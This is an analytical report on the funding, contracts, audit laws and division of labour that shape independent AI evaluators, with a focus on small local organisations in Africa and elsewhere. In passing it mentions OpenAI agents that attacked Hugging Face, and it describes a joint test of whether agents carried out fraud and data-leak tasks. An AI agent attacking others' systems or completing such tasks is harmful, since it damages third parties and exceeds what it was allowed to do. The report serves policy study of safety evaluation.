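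METR shows how quickly an evaluator's finances can change. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The figures are not directly comparable, because METR may receive the new money over several years. METR lists many supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

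METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the amount it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* An evaluator in Nairobi that received a large grant could run short of researchers to hire much sooner, since fewer people there can do the work.

### Donations from developers' employees

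METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers. METR's *Why donate?* extends the ban to gifts made at an employee's direction, such as those paid through a donation fund.

METR used to be less strict. An undated fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, from the account elizabethbarnes, said METR was open to donations from developers' employees if the donations made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. The post counted these donations among METR's conflicting incentives.

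AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage argues that these donors know "where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Someone who has seen poor safety work from the inside may well be the donor most willing to pay for a critical report. AVERI also had a practical reason to accept their money, because it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff.

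The main objection to donations from employees is that many of them own shares in their company, so a damaging evaluation could make them poorer. Even if no donor threatens anyone, more critical evaluators will grow more slowly if enough donors prefer evaluators whose conclusions seem reasonable to people who work in AI companies. This argument is plausible, but there is no published evidence yet that these incentives have changed an evaluation.

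A cap on donations from developers' staff limits the damage if those donors leave, but 50% is a very high cap. An eight-person evaluator that lost half its income would have to dismiss about half its staff. One that lost 20% of a $500,000 budget would have to find $100,000, enough to pay two people $50,000 each. Even if a local evaluator has few donors who work at developers, a foundation that supports it might have many, so the evaluator should ask where the foundation's money comes from. A pooled fund, in which an independent board decides who gets the money, puts more distance between donor and evaluator. CNBC quotes Anthropic as saying that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

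### What API credits buy

Developers also give evaluators API credits, which are prepaid use of their models, as Anthropic has done for research institutions in Australia. METR uses a large amount of free model access. Several developers provide it even when METR isn't running a particular evaluation, according to a forum post by elizabethbarnes.

Credits are useful because a thorough test can require tens of thousands of queries. AfriGuard, for example, left out the four extra wordings of each prompt when testing paid models to save money, and credits could have paid for those queries.

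A developer's credits pay only for queries to its own models. An evaluator with credits from one developer can afford to test five wordings of a question on that developer's model but only one on its rivals', which makes the scores hard to compare. Credits also can't pay rent, the test designer's salary, or the native speakers who grade the answers. In languages where machine grading is unreliable, those graders may cost more than the queries. Credits can also expire, as some given to African projects do.

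Credits add less to an evaluator's budget than their face value suggests. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator credits worth $100,000 at list price. If the evaluator had planned to spend $20,000 on that developer's models, it saves $20,000 in cash. The remaining $80,000 pays for extra queries that it had not considered worth buying, and it may lack the staff to use the results. The credits also probably cost the developer less than their list price. A cash grant for computing, which the evaluator could spend with any provider, would avoid most of these problems.

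### When the main funder leaves

In January 2025 the United States government froze almost all foreign aid, and in March it announced that it was cancelling about 83% of the programmes of USAID, its aid agency. USAID often reimbursed organisations after they had done the work, so some of them lost future income while still waiting to be repaid for money they had already spent.

Within about a week of the freeze, the health research institute icddr,b in Dhaka dismissed more than 1,000 people, most of them on a USAID-funded tuberculosis project, according to Bangladeshi newspapers. The institute stayed open because it had other donors and other research. Independent news outlets in some countries were in a weaker position. Reporters Without Borders said in February 2025 that about nine in ten Ukrainian outlets relied on grants, and that USAID was the main donor.

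Neither case involves an AI evaluator, and most funders leave less abruptly than a government closing its aid agency. But a developer that cuts its budget or changes strategy could stop paying a small evaluator just as suddenly. The evaluator would then need savings, other funders or a contractual right to notice, preferably all three.

Revenue at Redwood Research, an American AI safety laboratory, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The fall may look worse than it was, because American accounting rules often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it. The tax filing does not name the donors. Redwood had savings and still spent $2.9 million in 2024. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. In 2026 it worked with METR to investigate the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging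 Face.

Organisations without savings are more exposed. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also recounts the end of Coordinal Research, an independent AI safety project. Its founder described living on his own savings between six-month grants, in a field with "effectively one big funder". That funder, the American philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, had turned down his request for $1 million. The newsletter estimates that Coefficient Giving directs 30% to 40% of tracked AI safety funding. This estimate is rough at best, because the newsletter gives $336 million as the total for the organisation's AI safety grants in one passage and for its grants to all causes in another.

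Short grants can be reasonable when the task is short. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force on AI manipulation because the EU AI Office needed results before an August deadline. But a local evaluator that hired four people on a grant like this would have to start raising money for their continued salaries almost as soon as they arrived.

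### An invented budget

The following example shows how much the terms of a grant can matter. All of its figures are invented.

An evaluator in Nairobi has eight staff, who each cost $50,000 a year. It spends another $100,000 a year on rent, management, security, accounts and computing, including $20,000 on one developer's models, so it needs $500,000 a year. One of its grants has just ended, and the remaining funders give $300,000, enough for only four staff after its other costs. The developer offers one of two packages, each with a face value of $900,000 over three years.

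The project package provides up to $200,000 a year in cash, for the salaries of four people who will test the developer's models, and $100,000 a year in credits. The cash covers only staff in post, not rent, recruitment or training. The unrestricted package is all cash: $400,000 in the first year, $300,000 in the second and $200,000 in the third. The evaluator can spend this money on anything, including indirect costs, or save it.

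In both cases, two of the four people testing the developer's models leave for better-paid jobs at the end of the first year. Recruiting and training each replacement costs $20,000. The other funders continue to give $300,000 a year. The amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Project grant with credits** | | | | |
| Cash from other funders | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
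| Cash from the developer | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Credits at list price | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cash spending | 480 | 520 | 480 | 300 |
| Staff | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Savings at the end of the year | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Unrestricted cash** | | | | |
| Cash from other funders | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Cash from the developer | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Cash spending | 500 | 540 | 500 | 500 |
| Staff | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
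| Savings at the end of the year | 200 | 260 | 260 | 60 |

With the project package, the evaluator can replace both people in the second year, but this uses up the $20,000 it had saved. In the fourth year it has four staff, the same number it would have had without the developer. The $300,000 in credits saved it $60,000. Its other funders covered all the rent and management costs, even though half the staff worked on the developer's project. The developer's fair share would have been about $40,000 a year.

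With the unrestricted package, the evaluator still has eight staff in the fourth year, but it is paying four of them from savings. It will have money for only five in the fifth year unless it finds another funder. It has gained a year to look for one, with a full team and recent work to show.

Tapering the payments does not change these figures, since three equal payments of $300,000 would leave the same $260,000 at the end of the third year. A taper does help by showing the approaching loss in each year's budget while there is still time to act. It could do more if the developer added a smaller payment in the fourth year, at extra cost.

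The example also assumes that the developer's money displaces no other income. If $c$ were 0.76, as in the American study, the unrestricted $900,000 would add only about $219,000 to the evaluator's income over the three years, enough to pay the four extra salaries for roughly one year. If $c$ were about zero, the British figure for small charities, the table would not change. Keeping the other funders can therefore matter as much to the evaluator as the terms of the new grant.

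A developer's grant might also displace income in a way that neither charity study covers. A foundation that supports an evaluator for its independence may stop funding it once a developer pays half of the evaluator's costs. More generous terms would not bring the foundation back, and might make it more suspicious.

### How well unrestricted funding works

The best-known evidence for unrestricted funding comes from the gifts of MacKenzie Scott, an American philanthropist who gives large sums with almost no conditions. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research organisation that advises donors, surveyed and interviewed recipients over three years and published the study's final report, *Breaking the Mold*, in 2025. The median gift was $5 million. Most of the leaders who answered said the gift had strengthened their organisation's long-term finances, although critics had warned that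 recipients would expand and then collapse when the money ran out.

The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme is closer to the package in the invented budget. In the first phase, which began in 2016, Ford committed $1 billion and gave about 300 organisations five years of largely flexible money. It set part of this aside to strengthen areas such as financial management and leadership. NIRAS, a consultancy Ford hired to evaluate the programme, reported in 2022 that recipients had generally become stronger and more secure. It attributed this to the combination of long commitments, flexible money and support for the organisation itself.

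Both evaluations rely heavily on what recipients said about themselves. A director who has received $5 million and hopes for more has a reason to be positive, even in a confidential survey, and organisations that closed are less likely to answer one. Scott and Ford also chose organisations they already thought promising, some of which would have grown anyway. Neither evaluation shows what similar organisations would have done with the same amount in restricted grants.

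The British lottery study, which has a much better comparison group, complicates the case for unrestricted funding. The grants it examined paid for specific projects, yet small charities that received them kept the full value of the money and possibly survived longer. A project grant can evidently do lasting good if it pays for work the organisation wanted to do and leaves it with an activity that others will fund. The project package in the invented budget does neither, because only the developer has much reason to pay for more tests of its own models.

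The evidence on indirect costs is more concrete, because some of it comes from accounts. *Breaking the Starvation Cycle* (2022), by Humentum, which trains and advises charities on finance, compared what funders paid a group of organisations for administration with what it cost them. Administration cost about 17% on average, and funders covered about 11%. On a $200,000 project, that gap would leave $12,000 a year to be paid from other sources. The title refers to a cycle in which organisations underinvest in accounts, security and management, then look too weak to receive larger grants. The sample was small, and charities differ in what they count as administration.

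For an AI evaluator, the share of indirect costs could be higher, because storing dangerous test material securely or handling a developer's confidential information involves expenses that an ordinary charity doesn't have. An evaluator can try to include these costs in its price. Epoch AI, an American research organisation that studies trends in AI, says on its *support us* page that it aims to charge partners at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise their work. Epoch is well known and can afford to lose a client. A four-person evaluator with one interested developer has much less bargaining power, so a fixed rate for indirect costs in the developer's standard terms would help it more than a right to negotiate.

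If reduced fundraising causes most of the displacement, the funder can also ask the evaluator to keep raising money. Andreoni and Payne suggest making charities match part of a grant with new donations. But an evaluator with few possible donors could fail to find the match and lose the grant too. The British lottery required matching money only from charities with incomes of £5 million or more, which had to find at least 25% of a project's cost. For a small evaluator, the funder could pay for half a fundraising post instead. In the invented budget, that would cost $25,000 a year, compared with the $200,000 a year the evaluator has to replace when the developer leaves.

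## Contracts: which evaluation work reaches local organisations

A local evaluator can also sell its work. A contract has one advantage over a grant, because the buyer needs the result and may come back for another. But developers do most of their testing themselves (68%, by the ICML paper's count of system cards), and the same few outside groups appear repeatedly in the rest.

### How the work bypasses local evaluators

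In-house testing is often sensible because a developer's own staff can test a model every few days during training, without waiting for a contract or a security check. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, argues that outside tests can complement this work but can't replace it. It describes three jobs for an outsider: checking the developer's tests, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. An organisation that knows Amharic or Colombian welfare law could most easily do the third, but the Forum's examples of missing expertise come mostly from biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Forum also describes this kind of assessment as work for the developer's internal use, so people in Ethiopia or Colombia might never see the results.

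Developers also give away testing tools. OpenAI released Evals in 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses one model to probe another for bad behaviour. A new evaluator in Accra can use these tools and save months of programming. But a Ghanaian bank can also use them to check its customer chatbot, and may decide it doesn't need to hire an evaluator. The evaluator can still sell what the free tools lack, such as test questions in Twi and people who can judge the answers.

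A developer can also buy a testing company. In 2025 OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai and Anthropic hired the team behind Humanloop, two young companies that helped businesses test and improve their use of language models. Humanloop's platform closed that September, so its customers had to find another. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes a popular open-source tool that developers use to attack their own AI systems and find weaknesses. These companies sold software, and no frontier developer seems to have publicly bought a local safety evaluator. Such a purchase would be worse for the country than the loss of one or two employees, because the evaluator could no longer test its owner's models as an outsider, and its other clients might not trust it to test the owner's rivals.

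When developers hire outsiders, they tend to choose organisations they know. Accenture, a global consultancy, and four specialist groups from the United States and Britain (METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire) have all won roles as embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access to some of its internal models and staff. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. That may be true, but each contract also gives the winner experience that makes it a safer choice for the next one.

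### Why fixed costs keep small evaluators out

Developers want evidence that an evaluator can protect confidential information before they share any. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to show this "security readiness" before they get access. The evaluator may need locked-down computers, an outside security check, liability insurance and a lawyer who can read a long American contract. Most of these costs are the same whether the evaluator has one contract a year or ten.

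If $v$ is the cost of doing the work on one contract, $F$ is the yearly fixed cost of being eligible and $n$ is the number of contracts, then

$$\text{cost per contract} = v + \frac{F}{n}$$

To use invented figures, suppose $F$ is $70,000 for every evaluator. A large evaluator in San Francisco spends $90,000 on the work itself, and a local one spends $60,000 because its salaries are lower.

| | Large evaluator, ten contracts a year | Local evaluator, one contract | Local evaluator, two contracts |
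|---|---|---|---|
| Work on each contract | $90,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Share of fixed costs | $7,000 | $70,000 | $35,000 |
| Total cost per contract | $97,000 | $130,000 | $95,000 |

The local evaluator does the work for a third less than its rival but loses the bid. If it had a second contract in the same year, it would be slightly cheaper overall. A developer that buys one evaluation at a time will therefore keep finding local organisations too expensive.

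Large jobs can also require more computing than a small evaluator can afford. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is 80% of the yearly budget of the eight-person Nairobi evaluator in the earlier example. No organisation of that size could have taken on the investigation without free credits or a client that paid for computing in advance.

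### Competing with a large company or supplying it

Economists have studied for decades how the arrival of a foreign multinational affects domestic companies. Their answers depend heavily on whether the domestic company competes with the multinational or supplies it.

The best-known negative finding comes from Venezuela. In *Do Domestic Firms Benefit from Direct Foreign Investment?*, Harrison and Aitken (1999) followed individual plants year by year as foreign ownership changed. An earlier version, *Do domestic firms benefit from foreign direct investment?*, covered more than 4,000 firms from 1975 to 1989. Plants that received foreign investment tended to be more productive, though this result was reliable only for small plants. Plants that remained entirely domestically owned became less productive as foreign investment increased. Harrison and Aitken found that the two effects nearly cancelled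 out nationally and that the joint ventures seemed to capture all the gains.

They suggested that domestic plants had lost customers to the foreign ones and had to spread their fixed costs over fewer sales. The same would happen to the local evaluator in the table if it lost one of its two contracts to a developer's free tool or a foreign consultancy. Its cost per contract would rise from $95,000 to $130,000, even if its staff were just as good.

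Javorcik (2004), in *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, tested whether domestic suppliers benefit from foreign investment. A multinational has good reason to keep its methods from competitors, but it gains if its suppliers improve. Javorcik used survey data from Lithuania for 1996 to 2000, covering companies that produced about 85% of output in each sector. For each manufacturing industry, she estimated the share of output that went to sectors with foreign-owned companies. Where this share was 4 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, domestic companies in the supplying industry produced about 15% more from the same inputs. She found no reliable benefit for domestic companies in the same industry as the foreign-owned ones.

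Javorcik also reports a survey in neighbouring Latvia that found both effects at once. A third of the companies that supplied multinationals said they had received help from these customers. Among Latvian companies asked about foreign competitors in their own sector, 29% said they had lost market share to them. She also describes a Czech maker of metal castings whose first multinational customer sent staff for two days every month to improve its quality control. The Czech company then used the new methods on products for other customers.

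Unlike the Lithuanian data, Costa Rican tax records show which companies sold to a multinational, because companies must report every customer and supplier with whom they do more than about $4,200 of business a year. *The Effects of Joining Multinational Supply Chains* (Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez, 2021) uses these records to follow 3,697 domestic companies that made their first sale to one of 444 multinationals between 2010 and 2015. It compares each company with others in the same sector and province that had not yet made such a sale, had made one earlier or never did. The new suppliers averaged about 17 workers. Their first sales to a multinational averaged $62,400, about the size of a modest evaluation contract, and made up 19% of their sales that year.

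Four years later, the new suppliers had 26% more workers and were 4% to 9% more productive. In the first year, though, their sales to other buyers fell by 19%, probably because they had too few staff and machines to serve all their customers. By the fourth year, those sales were 20% above their original level, mostly because of new customers.

Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues found no sign that the new suppliers had been growing faster beforehand, though multinationals may still pick companies that are about to grow. They also studied a government programme that scored domestic companies and gave multinationals shortlists of similar candidates. The companies chosen did better than those passed over, in line with the main result, although this group was small. Companies that started selling to the government or to a large domestic buyer saw the same early fall in other sales, but their later growth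 was clearly different, so sales volume alone can't explain the gain. In surveys, suppliers mentioned improvements in their management, products and reputation.

The Costa Rican records also cast doubt on part of the older evidence, because sector averages like those used in Lithuania predicted less than 1% of the actual links between companies and multinationals in Costa Rica. Both studies found that suppliers can gain, but the Costa Rican figures deserve much more weight.

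### How far this applies to evaluators

The distinction between competitors and suppliers is useful for evaluators too. An evaluator that runs standard English tests for local companies competes with a developer's free tools and with every consultancy that can use them, while one that writes and grades fraud scenarios in Kiswahili offers work a developer may want to buy. It would be better off making that work its main business before the developer arrives, rather than waiting until its other clients have left.

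Evaluators are also likely to see the early fall in work for other clients that the Costa Rican suppliers saw. If two people in an organisation of eight spend the year on a developer's contract, a quarter of its staff are unavailable to the ministry or consumer group that used to rely on them. The Costa Rican suppliers recovered because they could hire, but an evaluator in a language community with only three qualified people can't, so its work for others might never fully recover.

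The benefits are less certain. A better part makes a better car, so a car company's supplier improves by pleasing its customer. A developer may prefer a mild evaluation to a good one, and an evaluator that learns to please it could grow while becoming less useful to the public. Costa Rica also had hundreds of multinationals, so a supplier could use its new reputation to find another. After four years, the new suppliers were selling to 1.2 additional multinationals on average. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a local evaluator's new customers would more likely be banks, hospitals and governments that use AI.

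Local partners may affect who gets the work. Javorcik found that suppliers in Lithuania gained from projects with shared foreign and domestic ownership, but she found no such gain from wholly foreign-owned projects. In the Latvian survey, more than half of the jointly owned companies bought their inputs locally, compared with 9% of the wholly foreign-owned ones. She attributes this to domestic partners already knowing the local suppliers. Similarly, a developer that sets up a testing project with a university in Nairobi may discover evaluators its head office has never heard of.

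### When nobody is buying

Evaluation contracts need willing buyers, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that most of the Global South has none. They say this is why they found fewer than twenty published audits there in ten years, or only ten to fifteen by their strictest definition. They found no fully published outside audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Researchers have listed 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Britain, by contrast, has 84 companies that specialise in checking AI systems.

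They support the argument with the experience of their own organisation, Eticas. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and Germany's development agency, GIZ, assessed thirteen AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a chatbot for farmers in Kenya and India. The teams willingly shared their code and data, but a team that fixed every problem gained no certificate, no advantage in bidding for public contracts and no extra funding. Every project in Eticas's record happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for it. In one case, Eticas audited a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. It delivered the report in March 2020, but the institutions that ordered the audit never published it.

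Galdon Clavell and Magaard ask anyone who funds or buys an AI system to accept five conditions. The funder should require an independent evaluation and pay for it from the system's own budget, with closer scrutiny of systems that have more power over people. The evaluation should examine what happens to those people as well as the model's test scores, and it should involve local experts and communities. Funders should add AI risk to the checks they already make on applicants and to their existing studies of results. The contract should guarantee, before anyone knows the findings, that they will be published. The money should also produce open tests and tools that work with any company's models.

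The last condition is partly a response to a $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026 for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money but worry that a generation of projects will depend on one company's model and on tests developed by the same company.

Eticas's interest in selling audits doesn't make these conditions wrong, but its own record shows a weakness in the argument. GIZ created demand for thirteen assessments, and a foreign organisation carried them out with local project teams. Demand may be necessary for a local industry but not sufficient. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise this and add that each region using these systems must develop and keep its own ability to evaluate them. Without that requirement, a funder could meet all five conditions by hiring the same foreign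 consultancy every time.

When the law requires audits, most of the work can go to a few large firms, as it has in financial auditing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that American securities law created the modern auditing profession in the 1930s. Four firms now dominate it in most rich countries. In 2019 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority put their share of audits among the country's 350 largest listed companies at 97%.

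### Telling missing demand from crowding out

The timing supports a lack of demand as the explanation for the shortage. Galdon Clavell and Magaard trace the shortage back ten years, but OpenAI and Anthropic announced their Indian offices only in 2025, so those offices can't have caused most of it. Their count also includes audits of systems in use, such as welfare algorithms, and frontier developers have never offered to do those audits. The count is much weaker evidence about who would test a chatbot in Hausa.

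From now on, the two explanations predict different things. If weak demand is the problem, local evaluators should have staff with too little to do, and should grow when a funder starts to require evaluations, whether or not a developer has an office nearby. If the developer is crowding them out, they should have vacancies they can't fill, or buyers who choose a free tool or a foreign firm instead. They should also grow more slowly near the developer's office than in similar cities without one.

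Records of bids would be the most useful evidence. A development bank could publish who applied for each evaluation contract, who won and why the others lost. A contract with no local bidders suggests that no local organisation was able to bid, perhaps because there had never been enough work to sustain one. If a qualified local organisation keeps losing because it lacks a security certificate, more demand won't help it much. A city could have both problems at once, and they would need different remedies.

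### The demand that law creates

Governments have begun to require or encourage outside checks on frontier developers, mostly in the places where evaluators are already strongest.

The clearest obligation comes from Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. Its audit rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main duties, which include following the company's own published safety framework.

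The act sets no minimum size for auditors and doesn't explicitly exclude foreign ones. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can limit their notes and copies, which could mean weeks in California for a team from Nairobi. An evaluator that depends on a developer's grant might also fail the independence test, since the act doesn't define "financial interest".

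In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects the rules to shrink the field of auditors considerably at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may have no formal auditing experience. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, note that the state has no licence, register or professional board for these auditors. They helped found a company that sells AI assurance, so they have an interest in a new profession. Without a licence requirement, a small evaluator can enter the market more easily, but a nervous developer has another reason to choose a well-known firm.

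Even then, the act would create little local work. If ten companies met both thresholds, there would be ten audits a year. Each would concentrate on catastrophic risks, which the Illinois General Assembly defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Thousands of small frauds in Kiswahili would not qualify. The act requires developers to publish which languages each new model supports, but not to test the model's safety in those languages.

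California has taken a softer approach. Under SB 813, the state will oversee "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. These organisations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The scheme is voluntary, so it gives approved evaluators a credential but no guaranteed customers. CIO Dive reported that a second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A group of experts will advise in November 2026 on whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A cheap place on the register could greatly help an unknown evaluator in Bogotá, provided that the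 state accepts foreign applicants and keeps the paperwork manageable.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, may offer more. It is voluntary, but most of the leading American developers have signed at least its safety chapter. Signatories to that chapter promise to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the external test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. An open call would at least let an evaluator in Riga or Valletta apply, although it must have technical experience, expertise in the particular risk and adequate information security.

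The Code names harmful manipulation as one of its risks, including attempts to influence large numbers of people or distort elections. Someone who follows Latvian politics in Latvian and Russian would probably notice things that a team in London would miss. The Code is less useful to evaluators outside the EU because it concerns risks to the European market. A developer could hire a Kenyan organisation to help meet its obligations, but has no particular reason to.

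### Joint and shared audits

For decades, France has tried to spread work among auditors by requiring companies that publish group accounts to appoint two separate audit firms. The firms divide the work, review each other's share and sign a single opinion, for which both are responsible. Supporters credit the rule with helping Mazars, a French firm, grow large enough to audit major companies. But the law doesn't require either auditor to be small, and many of the largest companies choose two of the Big Four firms. Denmark ended a similar rule in 2005, and most Danish companies then returned to using one auditor. Researchers still disagree about the cost and quality of joint audits.

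In 2019 the British competition authority recommended joint audits for most of the 350 largest listed companies, with at least one auditor from outside the big four. The government preferred a weaker version called "managed shared audit", in which one lead firm would sign the accounts and a smaller firm would audit a meaningful share of the company's subsidiaries. Ministers confirmed the plan in 2022 and promised a draft bill in 2024, but shelved the reform in January 2026, so British companies have never been required to use this arrangement.

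In AI, a joint evaluation might pair a large evaluator with a local one that does 30% of the work. Under the earlier invented figures, this would be affordable if the local evaluator's fixed costs were low. The large evaluator's share would cost $70,000, made up of $63,000 for the work and $7,000 in fixed costs. The local evaluator's share would cost $88,000, made up of $18,000 for the work and its full $70,000 in fixed costs. The total would be $158,000, compared with $97,000 for the large evaluator alone. If the local evaluator's fixed costs were only $10,000, the total would be $98,000, plus the cost of coordination.

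A joint evaluation is therefore realistic only if someone deals with the fixed costs first. The French experience also suggests that the contract should require one evaluator to be local, since a developer with a free choice might pair METR with Apollo. A shared evaluation is easier to organise, because the local partner could test the model in three languages and leave the rest to the lead evaluator. But the lead would write the conclusions, and could leave out a finding it misunderstood or thought unimportant. Letting the local partner sign the conclusions, or at least write its own chapter, would reduce that risk.

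### Minimum shares for local subcontractors

A funder could also require the main contractor to pass a fixed share of the money to local organisations. South Africa's 2017 procurement rules similarly required winners of public contracts above 30 million rand to subcontract, where feasible, at least 30% to designated groups, such as small black-owned businesses. Later rules dropped the requirement.

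If a region had ten evaluation contracts a year worth $100,000 each, a 30% floor would bring local organisations $300,000, enough to pay six people $50,000 each. A contractor could still meet the floor by paying local organisations for translation and annotation while keeping the design and analysis for itself, or by paying its own branch office in the country. A better rule would count only locally governed organisations and reserve part of the money for designing tests and interpreting results. It should also allow exceptions, because where only one local evaluator exists, a strict floor would let that evaluator charge almost any price or would delay the test until that evaluator was available.

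### Security that matches the access

None of these terms will work for long if an evaluator has to spend $70,000 before it can bid. The simplest remedy is to require less security when there is less to protect. An evaluator testing a public chatbot in Wolof through the ordinary interface sees only what a paying customer could see. It should protect its test questions and any dangerous answers, but it doesn't need the security suited to a team handling a model's weights. If the local evaluator's fixed costs fell to $10,000, its single contract would cost a total of $70,000, well below the large evaluator's $97,000.

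The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, already says that access should vary with the type of assessment and that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need. Developers could take the small further step of publishing the security requirements for each level of access, so that an evaluator could see in advance which contracts it could afford to seek.

This solution could keep local evaluators at the lowest level. Testing an unreleased model, or a version with its safeguards removed, shows more about what could go wrong, and that work would still go to the few organisations with expensive security. If five evaluators shared a secure testing room at a university and the total fixed cost stayed at $70,000, each would pay $14,000. A developer with a regional office could also provide a room and computers, much as the Illinois act allows it to keep auditors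 on its premises. That would be cheaper for the evaluators, but they would depend on the developer for the room as well as the model.

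## Division of labour: what local staff learn in a joint evaluation

A local evaluator that joins a larger partner's evaluation usually translates the test questions or grades the answers in its own language, while the partner writes the scoring rules and runs the models. The local staff get better at their own tasks but get little practice at the others, so they may be unable to carry out an evaluation alone after the partner leaves.

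### What annotators don't see

In July 2025, government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents, systems that can use software tools to do things like send emails or move money. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, so annotators had 312 records to read per language. For each record, they decided whether the agent had refused, partly carried out or completed a harmful task. They also noted whether it had kept to the right language, whether it made sense and whether it had invented anything.

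This is skilled work, but the annotators received their records from Singapore's institute, which had already run the models and dealt with the technical problems, such as agents getting stuck repeating the same step. The instructions for the automated judges (language models that grade the agents) also needed rewriting, because the first version listed only ways to fail and the judges sometimes marked a success as a failure. Someone who sees only the finished records doesn't learn how to find such faults.

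French staff ran a version of the test on a model they hosted themselves. The judge had to work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew. The French team rewrote the judge's instructions to replace that question with one about whether the agent's tools had failed, and tried the new instructions straight away. South Korea's institute ran one model at eleven randomness settings, five times each, and found that the setting made no significant difference to safety.

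Nobody seems to have measured what staff at any of these institutes could do before and after the exercise. Staff discussed methods throughout, so the annotators presumably learned something about the other jobs. Some indirect evidence from health research suggests that junior work doesn't produce enough leaders. Wight (2008), in *Most of our social scientists are not institution based*, mentions large HIV research programmes in Tanzania and Uganda that had trained local junior social scientists for over ten years but still couldn't fill senior posts locally, even on international salaries. Emigration and poor schooling may explain part of this.

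### Four questions about control

Adan and colleagues give the most detailed account of who does what in AI evaluation. Their PAAI framework is named for power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power consists of design authority and infrastructure authority, and Adan and colleagues divide design authority further into framework authority and content authority. An evaluator with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, while one with content authority supplies tasks, data or translations under somebody else's rules. A team that writes ten good fraud tasks has content authority, but it lacks framework authority if its partner decides whether an agent passes if it starts a fraud and then stops.

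Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets resources, including how long the resources last and whether it runs the models itself or works on another team's results. Adequacy covers whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to describe. An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, publish the results and keep operating without approval from whoever supplies its resources.

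The two kinds of authority combine into four arrangements:

| | Evaluator controls at least part of the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator controls the design** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| **Others control most or all of the design** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

A team in dependent innovation needs secure computing and model access, but more computers wouldn't be enough for a team in extractive collaboration, because it would still be answering somebody else's questions. "Extractive" is a harsh word for some of the cases it covers, including one in which Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and its staff became co-authors.

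### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues looked for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept twelve projects. Three researchers independently classified each project using public documents, then resolved their disagreements.

| Project | Subject | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
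|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual test | Chatbot safety in ten languages | External | External | None |
| Kenya in the joint agent test | Fraud and leaks | Partly African | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| University of Barcelona | Fetal ultrasound | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness | African | External | Partial |
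| AfroBench | 15 kinds of task, 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
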